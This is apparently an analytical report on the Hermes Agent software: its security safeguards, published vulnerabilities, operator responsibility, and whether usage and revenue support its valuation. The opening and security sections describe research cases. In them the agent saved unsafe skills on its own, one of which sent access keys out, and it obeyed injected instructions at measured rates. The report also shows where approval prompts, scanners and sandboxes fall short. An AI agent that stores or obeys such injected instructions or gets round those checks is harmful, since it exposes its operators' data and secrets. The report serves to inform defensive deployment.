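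The agent can also write a harmful skill itself. Mao and colleagues describe a case in which Hermes saved six files of skills and related material during practice, five of them unsafe. One logging procedure also collected the program's settings, which can include access keys, and sent them out. The background review had saved this procedure without anyone asking it to. The researchers then gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. Each time, it loaded unsafe skills and completed the task properly, but also caused the harm. Half of the practice tasks in this study were malicious, so the case is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does.

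A team that shares one Hermes agent also shares its skills. If the agent learns to send reports to a wrong address during the sales manager's session, it may do the same when a colleague asks for a report the next week. The company-wide skills that Nvidia describes could spread an error further, though a central reviewer would also have one place to catch it. Dash and colleagues left out memory shared by several users, so their results do not measure this risk.

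### What Hermes's safeguards cover

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, in a copy from July 2026, describes Hermes as a personal agent for a single operator and calls its approval prompts and scanners "heuristics". These safeguards catch accidents and crude attacks, but a determined attacker can get around them.

| Safeguard | Default | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Command approval | On, with a second model deciding most cases | Harmful commands that match no known pattern |
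| List of permitted users | On, and nobody can use the agent through a chat app until the company admits them | Differences in rank, since everyone admitted has the same rights |
| Sandbox for commands | Off, so commands run directly on the host computer | Plugins, outside tools and some scripts, which run elsewhere |
| Skill scanning | On for skills from outside | Skills that the agent writes, and attacks the scanner does not recognise |
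| Credential filtering | On | Plugins and other code inside the agent's own process |
| Removal of secrets from tool output | On | Secrets in an unusual format |
| Scanning of instruction files such as AGENTS.md | On | Emails and web pages that the agent opens during a task |

**Command approval.** Hermes flags commands that match a list of risky patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. In the default "smart" mode, a second model approves flagged commands that look harmless, blocks those that look dangerous and asks the user about the rest. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses to run the command. It refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, even if the user has turned approvals off. On machines with an employer's data, Nous Research recommends manual mode, in which a person decides on every flagged command.

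Scheduled jobs run with nobody there to approve flagged commands, so Hermes blocks those commands by default. The same setting governs scripts that the model writes, such as the one that adds up the sales figures, and a company may be tempted to relax it for all its jobs at once. Less obviously, if an employee answers "always" to an approval request, the exception can also apply to scheduled jobs. Someone who wants fewer interruptions may therefore change what the agent can do unattended. Nous Research lets administrators lock some settings so that employees cannot change them, which is worth the effort in any team.

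Everyone on an agent's list of permitted users has the same rights, so an intern has the same access as the finance director who shares the agent. Nous advises companies to run separate agents if they need different levels of access. The list also doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which a permitted user makes an innocent request but a document the agent reads contains the attack.

**Sandboxes.** Nous Research's documents differ on sandboxing. The *Security* page recommends Docker containers for production use and says that they remove the need for command approval, so Hermes skips the approval check inside them. But according to the July policy, a container for commands does not confine plugins, tools connected through MCP or the code-execution tool. For agents that read email or the open web, and for any shared agent, Nous Research specifies a sandbox around the entire program. A company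 should follow the stricter advice.

A container does not protect what the company puts into it. If the agent can write to a sales folder inside the container, a mistaken command can delete the sales files without an approval prompt. If the container has open internet access, the agent can send the files outside the company. Sharing files as read-only and limiting the agent to approved internet addresses would remove most of this risk.

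Nous supports two ways to sandbox the whole program, its own Docker image and Nvidia's OpenShell, which also enforces the rules in NemoClaw. With OpenShell, access keys never reach the sandbox's file system. The *AutoRedClaw* tests suggest that companies should not rely on a sandbox alone. Li and colleagues did not test Hermes, but they tested OpenClaw running inside NemoClaw at default settings. On average, the agent saved a malicious instruction in 56.2 percent of cases and obeyed one already in place in 50.9 percent. Without NemoClaw, the figures were 65.7 and 69.2 percent, respectively.

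These rates are higher than an ordinary company should expect, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked in a trial run, with OpenClaw as the default test agent. The rates are still consistent with the limits of a sandbox, which can keep the agent away from the payroll system but can't check whether an email the agent is allowed to send contains the wrong attachment. SeClaw, a stricter agent, lowered the two rates to 13.0 and 10.5 percent but completed only about half of its legitimate tasks, compared with about three-quarters for OpenClaw.

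**Credentials.** Hermes strips most access keys from the programs it starts, but it passes on any key that a skill declares it needs. Plugins run inside the agent's process and can read whatever the agent can. The best protection is to give the agent its own accounts with few rights. The agent that writes the sales report only needs to read one folder and post in one Slack channel, so someone who stole its keys could do far less than someone who stole the manager's password.

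### Published vulnerabilities

Prompt injection exploits a weakness of language models in general. Hermes also has ordinary software flaws, which Nous can fix. stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent*, a page that tracks the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, counted 41 in 2026 by mid-November, with an average severity of 6.07 out of 10. These are some of the most serious:

| Published | What could happen | Severity | Fix |
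|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | A malicious website could send commands to the agent (CVE-2026-53869) | 8.7 | Version 0.16.0 |
| August 28 | A message could lead the agent to overwrite its stored credentials (CVE-2026-82020) | 7.6 | Version 0.17.0 |
| August 28 | A break-in at an outside software project could put malicious code on the machines of Hermes users who installed its tool (CVE-2026-82021) | 9.0 | Version 0.19.0 |
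| September 3 | A malicious code project could run commands and expose access keys once a user opened it and sent any message (CVE-2026-71963) | 8.6 | A code change after version 0.21.0 |
| October 21 | A program with permission to start one automated task could obtain the tools of a more powerful one (CVE-2026-114463) | 7.5 | None named in the entry |

Several less severe entries concern the safeguards themselves. Those published on May 24 describe ways around the command approval, the scanner for instruction files and the skill scanner. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026), the advisory on the skill scanner, states that the vendor did not respond to the report, and many other entries contain the same sentence. The lack of response may reflect how Nous classifies such reports rather than carelessness. Its July policy treats ways around a scanner, and prompt injection that leads to nothing worse,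 as ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. The policy is consistent, but it means that buyers will not get a security notice for each of these reports.

The severity scores are rough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14625* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates one Hermes flaw 6.3 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 2.1 under version 4. The total of 41 is also a poor measure of how safe Hermes is compared with other agents, because more people look for flaws in popular open-source programs.

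*NousResearch hermes-agent Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects records of security flaws, listed 19 by early June and reported that public attack code existed for all of them. None was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, but the people who keep that list might never hear about an attack on a small firm's agent.

### Attackers who run Hermes themselves

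Criminals and spies can download Hermes like anyone else. Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an espionage operation in which attackers left the agent to work against the ministry without supervision. The investigators found the operation through a folder the attackers had left open on one of their own servers, and alerted the Thai authorities on July 15.

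In such a case the attacker runs the agent, and the victim does not need to have Hermes installed. Using or avoiding Hermes therefore does not change a company's exposure to these attacks. Nous can do little about them. The case matters for Nous's reputation and for security in general, but it should not count against Hermes when a company compares agents for its own staff.

### Who is responsible

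When a company hosts Hermes itself, it bears nearly all of the responsibility if something goes wrong, such as the agent sending customers' data to a stranger. The MIT licence disclaims any warranty or liability for the software. Under the security policy, the operator is responsible for reviewing outside skills and plugins, including their code, and a malicious skill that nobody reviewed does not count as a flaw in Hermes. Nous accepts private reports of real vulnerabilities, with a disclosure window of up to 90 days, but pays no rewards for them.

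Installing updates is the most regular part of running Hermes. Version 0.16.0 came out on June 5 and version 0.23.4 on November 23, so a new numbered series appeared about every three and a half weeks. Frequent releases deliver fixes quickly, but new versions can have flaws of their own. For example, version 0.16.0 fixed the June vulnerability listed in the table but was vulnerable to the attack on stored credentials.

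An update can also change the safeguards. Earlier releases of Hermes included tirith, an outside program that scanned commands. Nous Research removed it and notes that upgrading "enables nothing in its place", although Hermes's own command checks now look for some suspicious content. An employee who updates without reading the notes could keep relying on tirith without knowing it was removed.

A sensible routine is to test each new version on a second copy of the agent for a few days, but to install fixes for severe flaws at once. A named person has to be responsible for this. At a small firm, the job easily falls to whoever installed the agent, and the updates stop when that person leaves.

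The company is also responsible for its logs. Hermes sends no usage data to Nous, which is good for privacy but means that Nous cannot notice an attack on a customer's own installation. Hermes keeps logs on the machine where it runs, and on a default installation the agent's commands may be able to alter them. Copying the logs to a separate system solves that problem. The logs should also go back months because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the malicious text may no longer be in the model's context when the harm occurs. For example, someone may need the record of an email the agent opened in October to find out why it sent a report to a stranger in December.

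With a hosted version, Nous would presumably take over updates and server security. The customer would still decide which accounts the agent can use and who can give it instructions, and the contract would have to specify who pays when something goes wrong.

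## Do usage and revenue support a $1.5 billion valuation?

Nous's September revenue alone does not support a $1.5 billion valuation, which is about 42 times the company's annualized revenue. That price makes sense only if revenue grows several times over and Nous keeps a good part of it. Outside measurements confirm that people use Hermes Agent heavily, but most of the money they spend running it seems to go to other companies.

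### Clones, downloads and stars

When Nous announced the round, it reported more than 24 million clones of Hermes since February. A clone is a copy of a program's code, downloaded from a site such as GitHub, where Nous publishes Hermes. Much of this copying is automatic. An installer, a server that rebuilds itself or a test that starts from a fresh copy can create a clone each time it runs. A developer whose test system fetches the code 20 times per working day creates about 5,000 clones a year. Someone who installs Hermes on a laptop, an office computer and a server may account for three.

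The 24 million clones average about 107,000 a day over the 224 days between the release and the announcement. Hermes almost certainly did not gain that many new users every day for seven months. GitHub also shows a project's owners how many unique cloners it had in the previous 14 days. That count would be more informative, but Nous does not seem to have published it.

According to Dina, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 22 million downloads. This may be the same count from a slightly earlier date, in which case the two counts are not independent evidence. At 107,000 downloads a day, the gap of 2 million equals about 19 days, which would date the Journal's number to mid-September, the same time as its revenue figure.

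A GitHub star is a bookmark, and each account can give a project only one. Blasting News (2026) counted over 214,000 stars for Hermes in July and nearly 40,000 forks, which are copies that people keep under their own accounts, often to change the code. By November 25 it had 248,957 stars, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks AI agents. Stars are closer to a count of people than clones are, but they measure interest rather than use, since many people star programs they never install and many users never star anything. In July OpenClaw had over 370,000 stars, far more than Hermes, even though Hermes had overtaken it in daily token use on OpenRouter in May.

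### Is Hermes 2.5 percent of the world's tokens?

Nous also estimates that Hermes accounts for about 2.5 percent of global token usage. It has not published the calculation, but figures from OpenRouter provide a partial check.

On November 24, OpenRouter listed Hermes at 52.9 trillion tokens in one ranking and 1.75 trillion in another. The rankings did not state their periods, but these are almost certainly monthly and daily totals, since the first is 30 times the second. Hermes ranked first for the month, ahead of Claude Code at 46.6 trillion. On the latest day, Claude Code was slightly ahead of Hermes, and OpenClaw had only 488 billion tokens. The rankings cover only apps that opt into tracking, and they exclude people who connect directly to a model's developer, as many Claude Code users do.

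Nobody publishes a world total, so the table compares Hermes's 52.9 trillion with the totals of a few large providers. The monthly figures are based on a 30-day month.

| Provider and date | Tokens per month | 2.5 percent of that |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 80 trillion |
| Google, model APIs only, October 2026 | 1,382 trillion | 35 trillion |
| OpenRouter, ten leading models, September 2026 | about 340 trillion | 9 trillion |
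| OpenAI, API only, late 2025 | 258 trillion | 6 trillion |

An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The first row comes from Value The Markets' *Google's Token Processing* (2026) and includes the AI answers in Google's search results. For the second row, Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that API traffic was nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Over a 30-day month, that is about 1,382 trillion. The OpenRouter row adds up ten models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which totaled about 80 trillion tokens in what appears to be one week. For OpenAI, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) give an average of 8.6 trillion tokens a day.

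If only API traffic counts, the last three rows add up to about 1,980 trillion tokens, and Hermes's share is 2.7 percent. If all of Google's products count, the total is about 3,800 trillion and the share falls to 1.4 percent. Both totals are too low, because they leave out Anthropic, most of the Chinese market and ChatGPT itself, and some of the figures are old. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put its API traffic at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, and that rose to nearly 32 billion in October. The 52.9 trillion for Hermes is also too low, because it leaves out everyone who runs Hermes without OpenRouter.

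Nous's estimate is therefore plausible if "global" means something like API traffic from the larger providers. If it means all the tokens that AI products process, the real share is probably 1 percent or less. Either share would be remarkable for a program less than a year old.

Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a program or how much they pay. As The Decoder argued about Google's totals in 2025, token counts mainly reflect computing effort. One person can use a huge number of tokens on a single job, such as Nous's reorganisation of its own code.

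Hermes users also favour cheap models. Three versions of DeepSeek's Flash model handled 42 percent of the agent's tokens in a month this autumn, according to OpenRouter's page for Hermes. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive model, handled 2.4 percent. Hermes's share of global AI spending is therefore likely to be much smaller than its share of tokens.

### How Nous makes money

Nous sells monthly plans through Nous Portal. Each includes credits that pay for models and for tools such as web search. The credits in this table come from Nous Research's *The Agent That Grows With You* (2026), as of October. The last column is the number of subscribers that would produce $3 million a month, Nous's approximate revenue in mid-September, if they all had that plan.

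| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits | Subscribers for $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0, free models only | – |
| Plus | $20 | $22 | 150,000 |
| Super | $100 | $110 | 30,000 |
| Ultra | $200 | $220 | 15,000 |

The number of subscribers is not public. Customers can also buy extra credits. Nous has not disclosed how much it earns from credits, hosting or business contracts.

The credits are worth 10 percent more than the plan costs, so Nous loses money on a Plus customer who uses all $22 unless it pays less for the models than it charges. If it pays full price, it breaks even when a customer uses $20, or 91 percent, of the credits. It profits from customers who use less, partly because only some unused credits carry over. A Plus customer who uses $5 in a month has $17 left but can keep only $10.

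By late November, Nous Research no longer listed the credits in dollars on its page for hosted agents. Instead, it described Super as five times the usage of Plus, and Ultra as ten times. These ratios match the prices, so heavier users get no discount. The new descriptions could make it easier for Nous to adjust what a plan includes when its costs change.

Most of what Nous sells comes from other companies. According to Nous Research's guide to the Portal, Nous sends some requests through OpenRouter and others through other providers. Its tools also have outside suppliers, such as OpenAI for speech. Nous offers its own Hermes 4 models at a steep discount, but advises customers not to use them in Hermes Agent because it tuned them for chat rather than for long series of tool calls. It therefore steers agent users away from the models on which it could perhaps keep the most money.

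If a customer spends $100 on Claude through the Portal and Nous owes its suppliers $90, Nous could report either the full $100 as revenue or only the $10 it keeps, depending on its contracts and the accounting rules. Nous has not said which method it uses, and its margins are not public. This is the most important unknown in the valuation. The table assumes that the $36 million is the full amount customers paid.

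| Share that Nous keeps after paying suppliers | Annualized amount kept | Valuation divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $36 million | 42 |
| 50 percent | $18 million | 83 |
| 20 percent | $7.2 million | 208 |
| 5 percent | $1.8 million | 833 |

The last row is plausible for pure resale. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis from the research firm Sacra, reports that OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5 percent. Nous probably keeps more than 5 percent, since some customers leave credits unused and hosting and engineering can carry higher margins.

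Asplund's estimates also give a rough idea of what Hermes users spend in total. A 5 percent fee that brings in $140 million a year implies $233 million of spending a month, or about $0.93 per million tokens over 250 trillion tokens. Hermes's monthly tokens on OpenRouter would cost $49 million at this price. The agent's users choose cheaper models than average, but even at a third of the price they would spend $16 million a month, more than five times Nous's entire revenue.

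Very little of that traffic seems to pass through Nous. In the 30 days to early October, OpenRouter's *Nous Research API* recorded 1.29 trillion tokens, about 2 percent of Hermes's monthly total in November. The label may not cover everything sold through the Portal, and it excludes requests that take other routes. Still, the gap is so large that most Hermes users on OpenRouter probably pay OpenRouter directly.

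### Forty-two times revenue

The best available revenue figures come from the Journal, as relayed by Cadena 3. Nous reported annualized revenue of about $36 million in mid-September, based on about $3 million a month, and expected to pass $100 million before the end of the year. Nous does not appear to have published a newer figure.

The $1.5 billion valuation is 41.7 times Nous's revenue of $36 million. If the valuation includes the $90 million raised, subtracting that cash lowers the multiple only slightly, to about 39. At the same $1.5 billion valuation, the multiple would fall to 15 if Nous reached its revenue forecast.

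The forecast must also refer to annualized revenue. Going from $36 million to $100 million in three and a half months requires growth of about 34 percent a month. On that path, annualized revenue would be $48 million in mid-October, $64 million in mid-November and $86 million in mid-December, but Nous would take in only about $18 million between mid-September and New Year.

Token use on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than that. *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use* (Smith, 2026) recorded 629 billion tokens on May 26. By late November the daily figure was 1.75 trillion, or about 19 percent growth a month. The most recent growth may have been slower still. At 34 percent growth a month, the latest day in November should have been about 15 percent above the month's average, but it was almost exactly average.

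If revenue also grew by 19 percent a month from mid-September, it would reach about $65 million by the end of the year. To make up the remaining $35 million, Nous would need the equivalent of 35 contracts worth $1 million a year each, or about 146,000 more Plus subscribers. Hermes for Businesses is not on sale, so the contracts would have to come from the installations Nous already offers.

The forecast looks optimistic, although revenue could have grown faster than tokens if more users moved to the Portal or chose expensive models. Traffic on OpenRouter is also an imperfect guide to Nous's sales, and Nous knows its own order book and was forecasting only a few months ahead.

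Missing it would not necessarily lower the valuation. In February 2025, the Canadian model developer Cohere was on pace for just $70 million in annual revenue, 85 percent below the forecast it gave investors in 2023, according to Victor in *Why OpenAI Challenger Cohere Fell 85% Short of Its Revenue Forecast*. Later that year, Palazzolo and Muppidi reported in *The Startups Hoping to Unseat Scale AI* that Cohere was in talks to raise money at a $6.3 billion valuation, about 63 times its annualized revenue, which had reached $100 million.

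Suppose the new investors want to triple their money in five years, and buyers will then pay eight times revenue for a mature software company. Nous would have to be worth $4.5 billion and have annual revenue of about $560 million, nearly 16 times September's pace. Revenue would have to grow 73 percent a year for five years, or faster if the company issues new shares along the way. The multiple of eight also assumes ordinary software margins. A company that passes most of its revenue on to model suppliers would be worth much less per dollar of revenue.

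### What investors pay for similar companies

Other agent companies have raised money at high valuations this year. Instinct was valued at $10 billion, and Fortune (2026) put HappyRobot, whose agents handle calls and messages for logistics companies, at $1.2 billion in August. These valuations show that investors are eager to own agent companies, and HappyRobot's makes $1.5 billion for Nous look fairly normal. But without reliable revenue figures for either company, we can't calculate a revenue multiple to compare with Nous's.

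OpenRouter is the closest match for Nous Portal because both resell access to other developers' models, though OpenRouter is not an agent company. Asplund reports that the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for roughly $10 billion, or 71 times its estimated annualized revenue in July. Nous looks cheap by that measure at 42 times, though OpenRouter was already growing by 29 percent a month from a much larger base.

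The comparison may be misleading, because OpenRouter's revenue appears to consist only of its fee. OpenRouter's price is 71 times that revenue but only 3.6 times the total its customers spend on models, about $2.8 billion a year. If Nous's $36 million includes money it passes on to suppliers, the fair multiple for comparison is closer to 3.6 than to 71, and Nous looks very expensive. Even if it doesn't, the multiple of 71 is based on a price reported from talks, not on a completed sale.

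### Charging for a program that anyone can host

Nous appears to be moving toward an open-core business, in which the main program is free and companies pay for extras such as single sign-on, central controls and support. The free version attracts users whom a sales team would otherwise have to pay to reach. Some work for companies, and a few of those companies eventually need something the free version lacks. A tiny paying minority can support a business if Nous has something to sell them. If its September revenue had come entirely from Plus subscriptions, Nous would have had 150,000 subscribers, equal to only 0.6 percent of the number of clones.

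One objection to the valuation is that the MIT licence lets anyone sell Hermes, and several companies already do. Supercraft's *Hermes Agent Hosting* offers an always-on agent with daily backups, and Creative Tim includes up to three Hermes or OpenClaw agents in one plan and up to ten in another. Neither company had to pay to develop Hermes. Supercraft charges separately for model use because the cost of running an agent has no upper limit. That is also a risk for Nous if its plans promise too much model use.

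Nous's best reply is that customers prefer to buy from the program's maker. Nous controls the name and releases new versions quickly, and its engineers know the code best. Its setup guide also recommends Nous Portal, which gives Nous the first chance to sell to each new user. Some rivals also bring it business. Supercraft's customers, for example, can connect their agents to the Portal, so that Nous earns money from the models and Supercraft earns money from the server.

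This reply works well against small hosting firms, but less well against a large cloud company, which has its own brand and support staff. Nous also can't rely on customers finding it hard to leave, because it promises in *Nous Tool Gateway* that they can switch to their own accounts with the tool suppliers at any time. That makes it easier to sign up, but also limits how much Nous can charge.

GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and testing code, shows that the licence need not prevent a high valuation. Its core is also under the MIT licence, but larger customers pay for separately licensed features such as access controls and compliance reports. Investors valued GitLab at about $11 billion when it went public in October 2021. Rivals could copy the free core but not the paid features that big companies wanted most. Customers also kept their code and daily work in GitLab, which made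 switching inconvenient.

Docker is a warning that widely used free software may not bring in revenue as planned. Its container software became a standard tool for developers, and investors valued the company at over $1 billion in 2015. But businesses with many containers also needed a way to manage them, and much of the industry settled on Kubernetes, a free program from Google that the big cloud companies sold as a service. Docker sold its enterprise business to Mirantis in 2019 and only later recovered, by charging larger companies for its desktop program.

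Nous is currently in a position more like Docker's. Individuals like the program, but companies already have other ways to run it and can get some of the controls they would otherwise pay for free from Nvidia. Nous does have an advantage that Docker lacked. Every task an agent performs uses tokens, and Nous can earn some money on them from the first day. To follow GitLab, it would need to build features that businesses will pay for and that a competitor cannot simply download.
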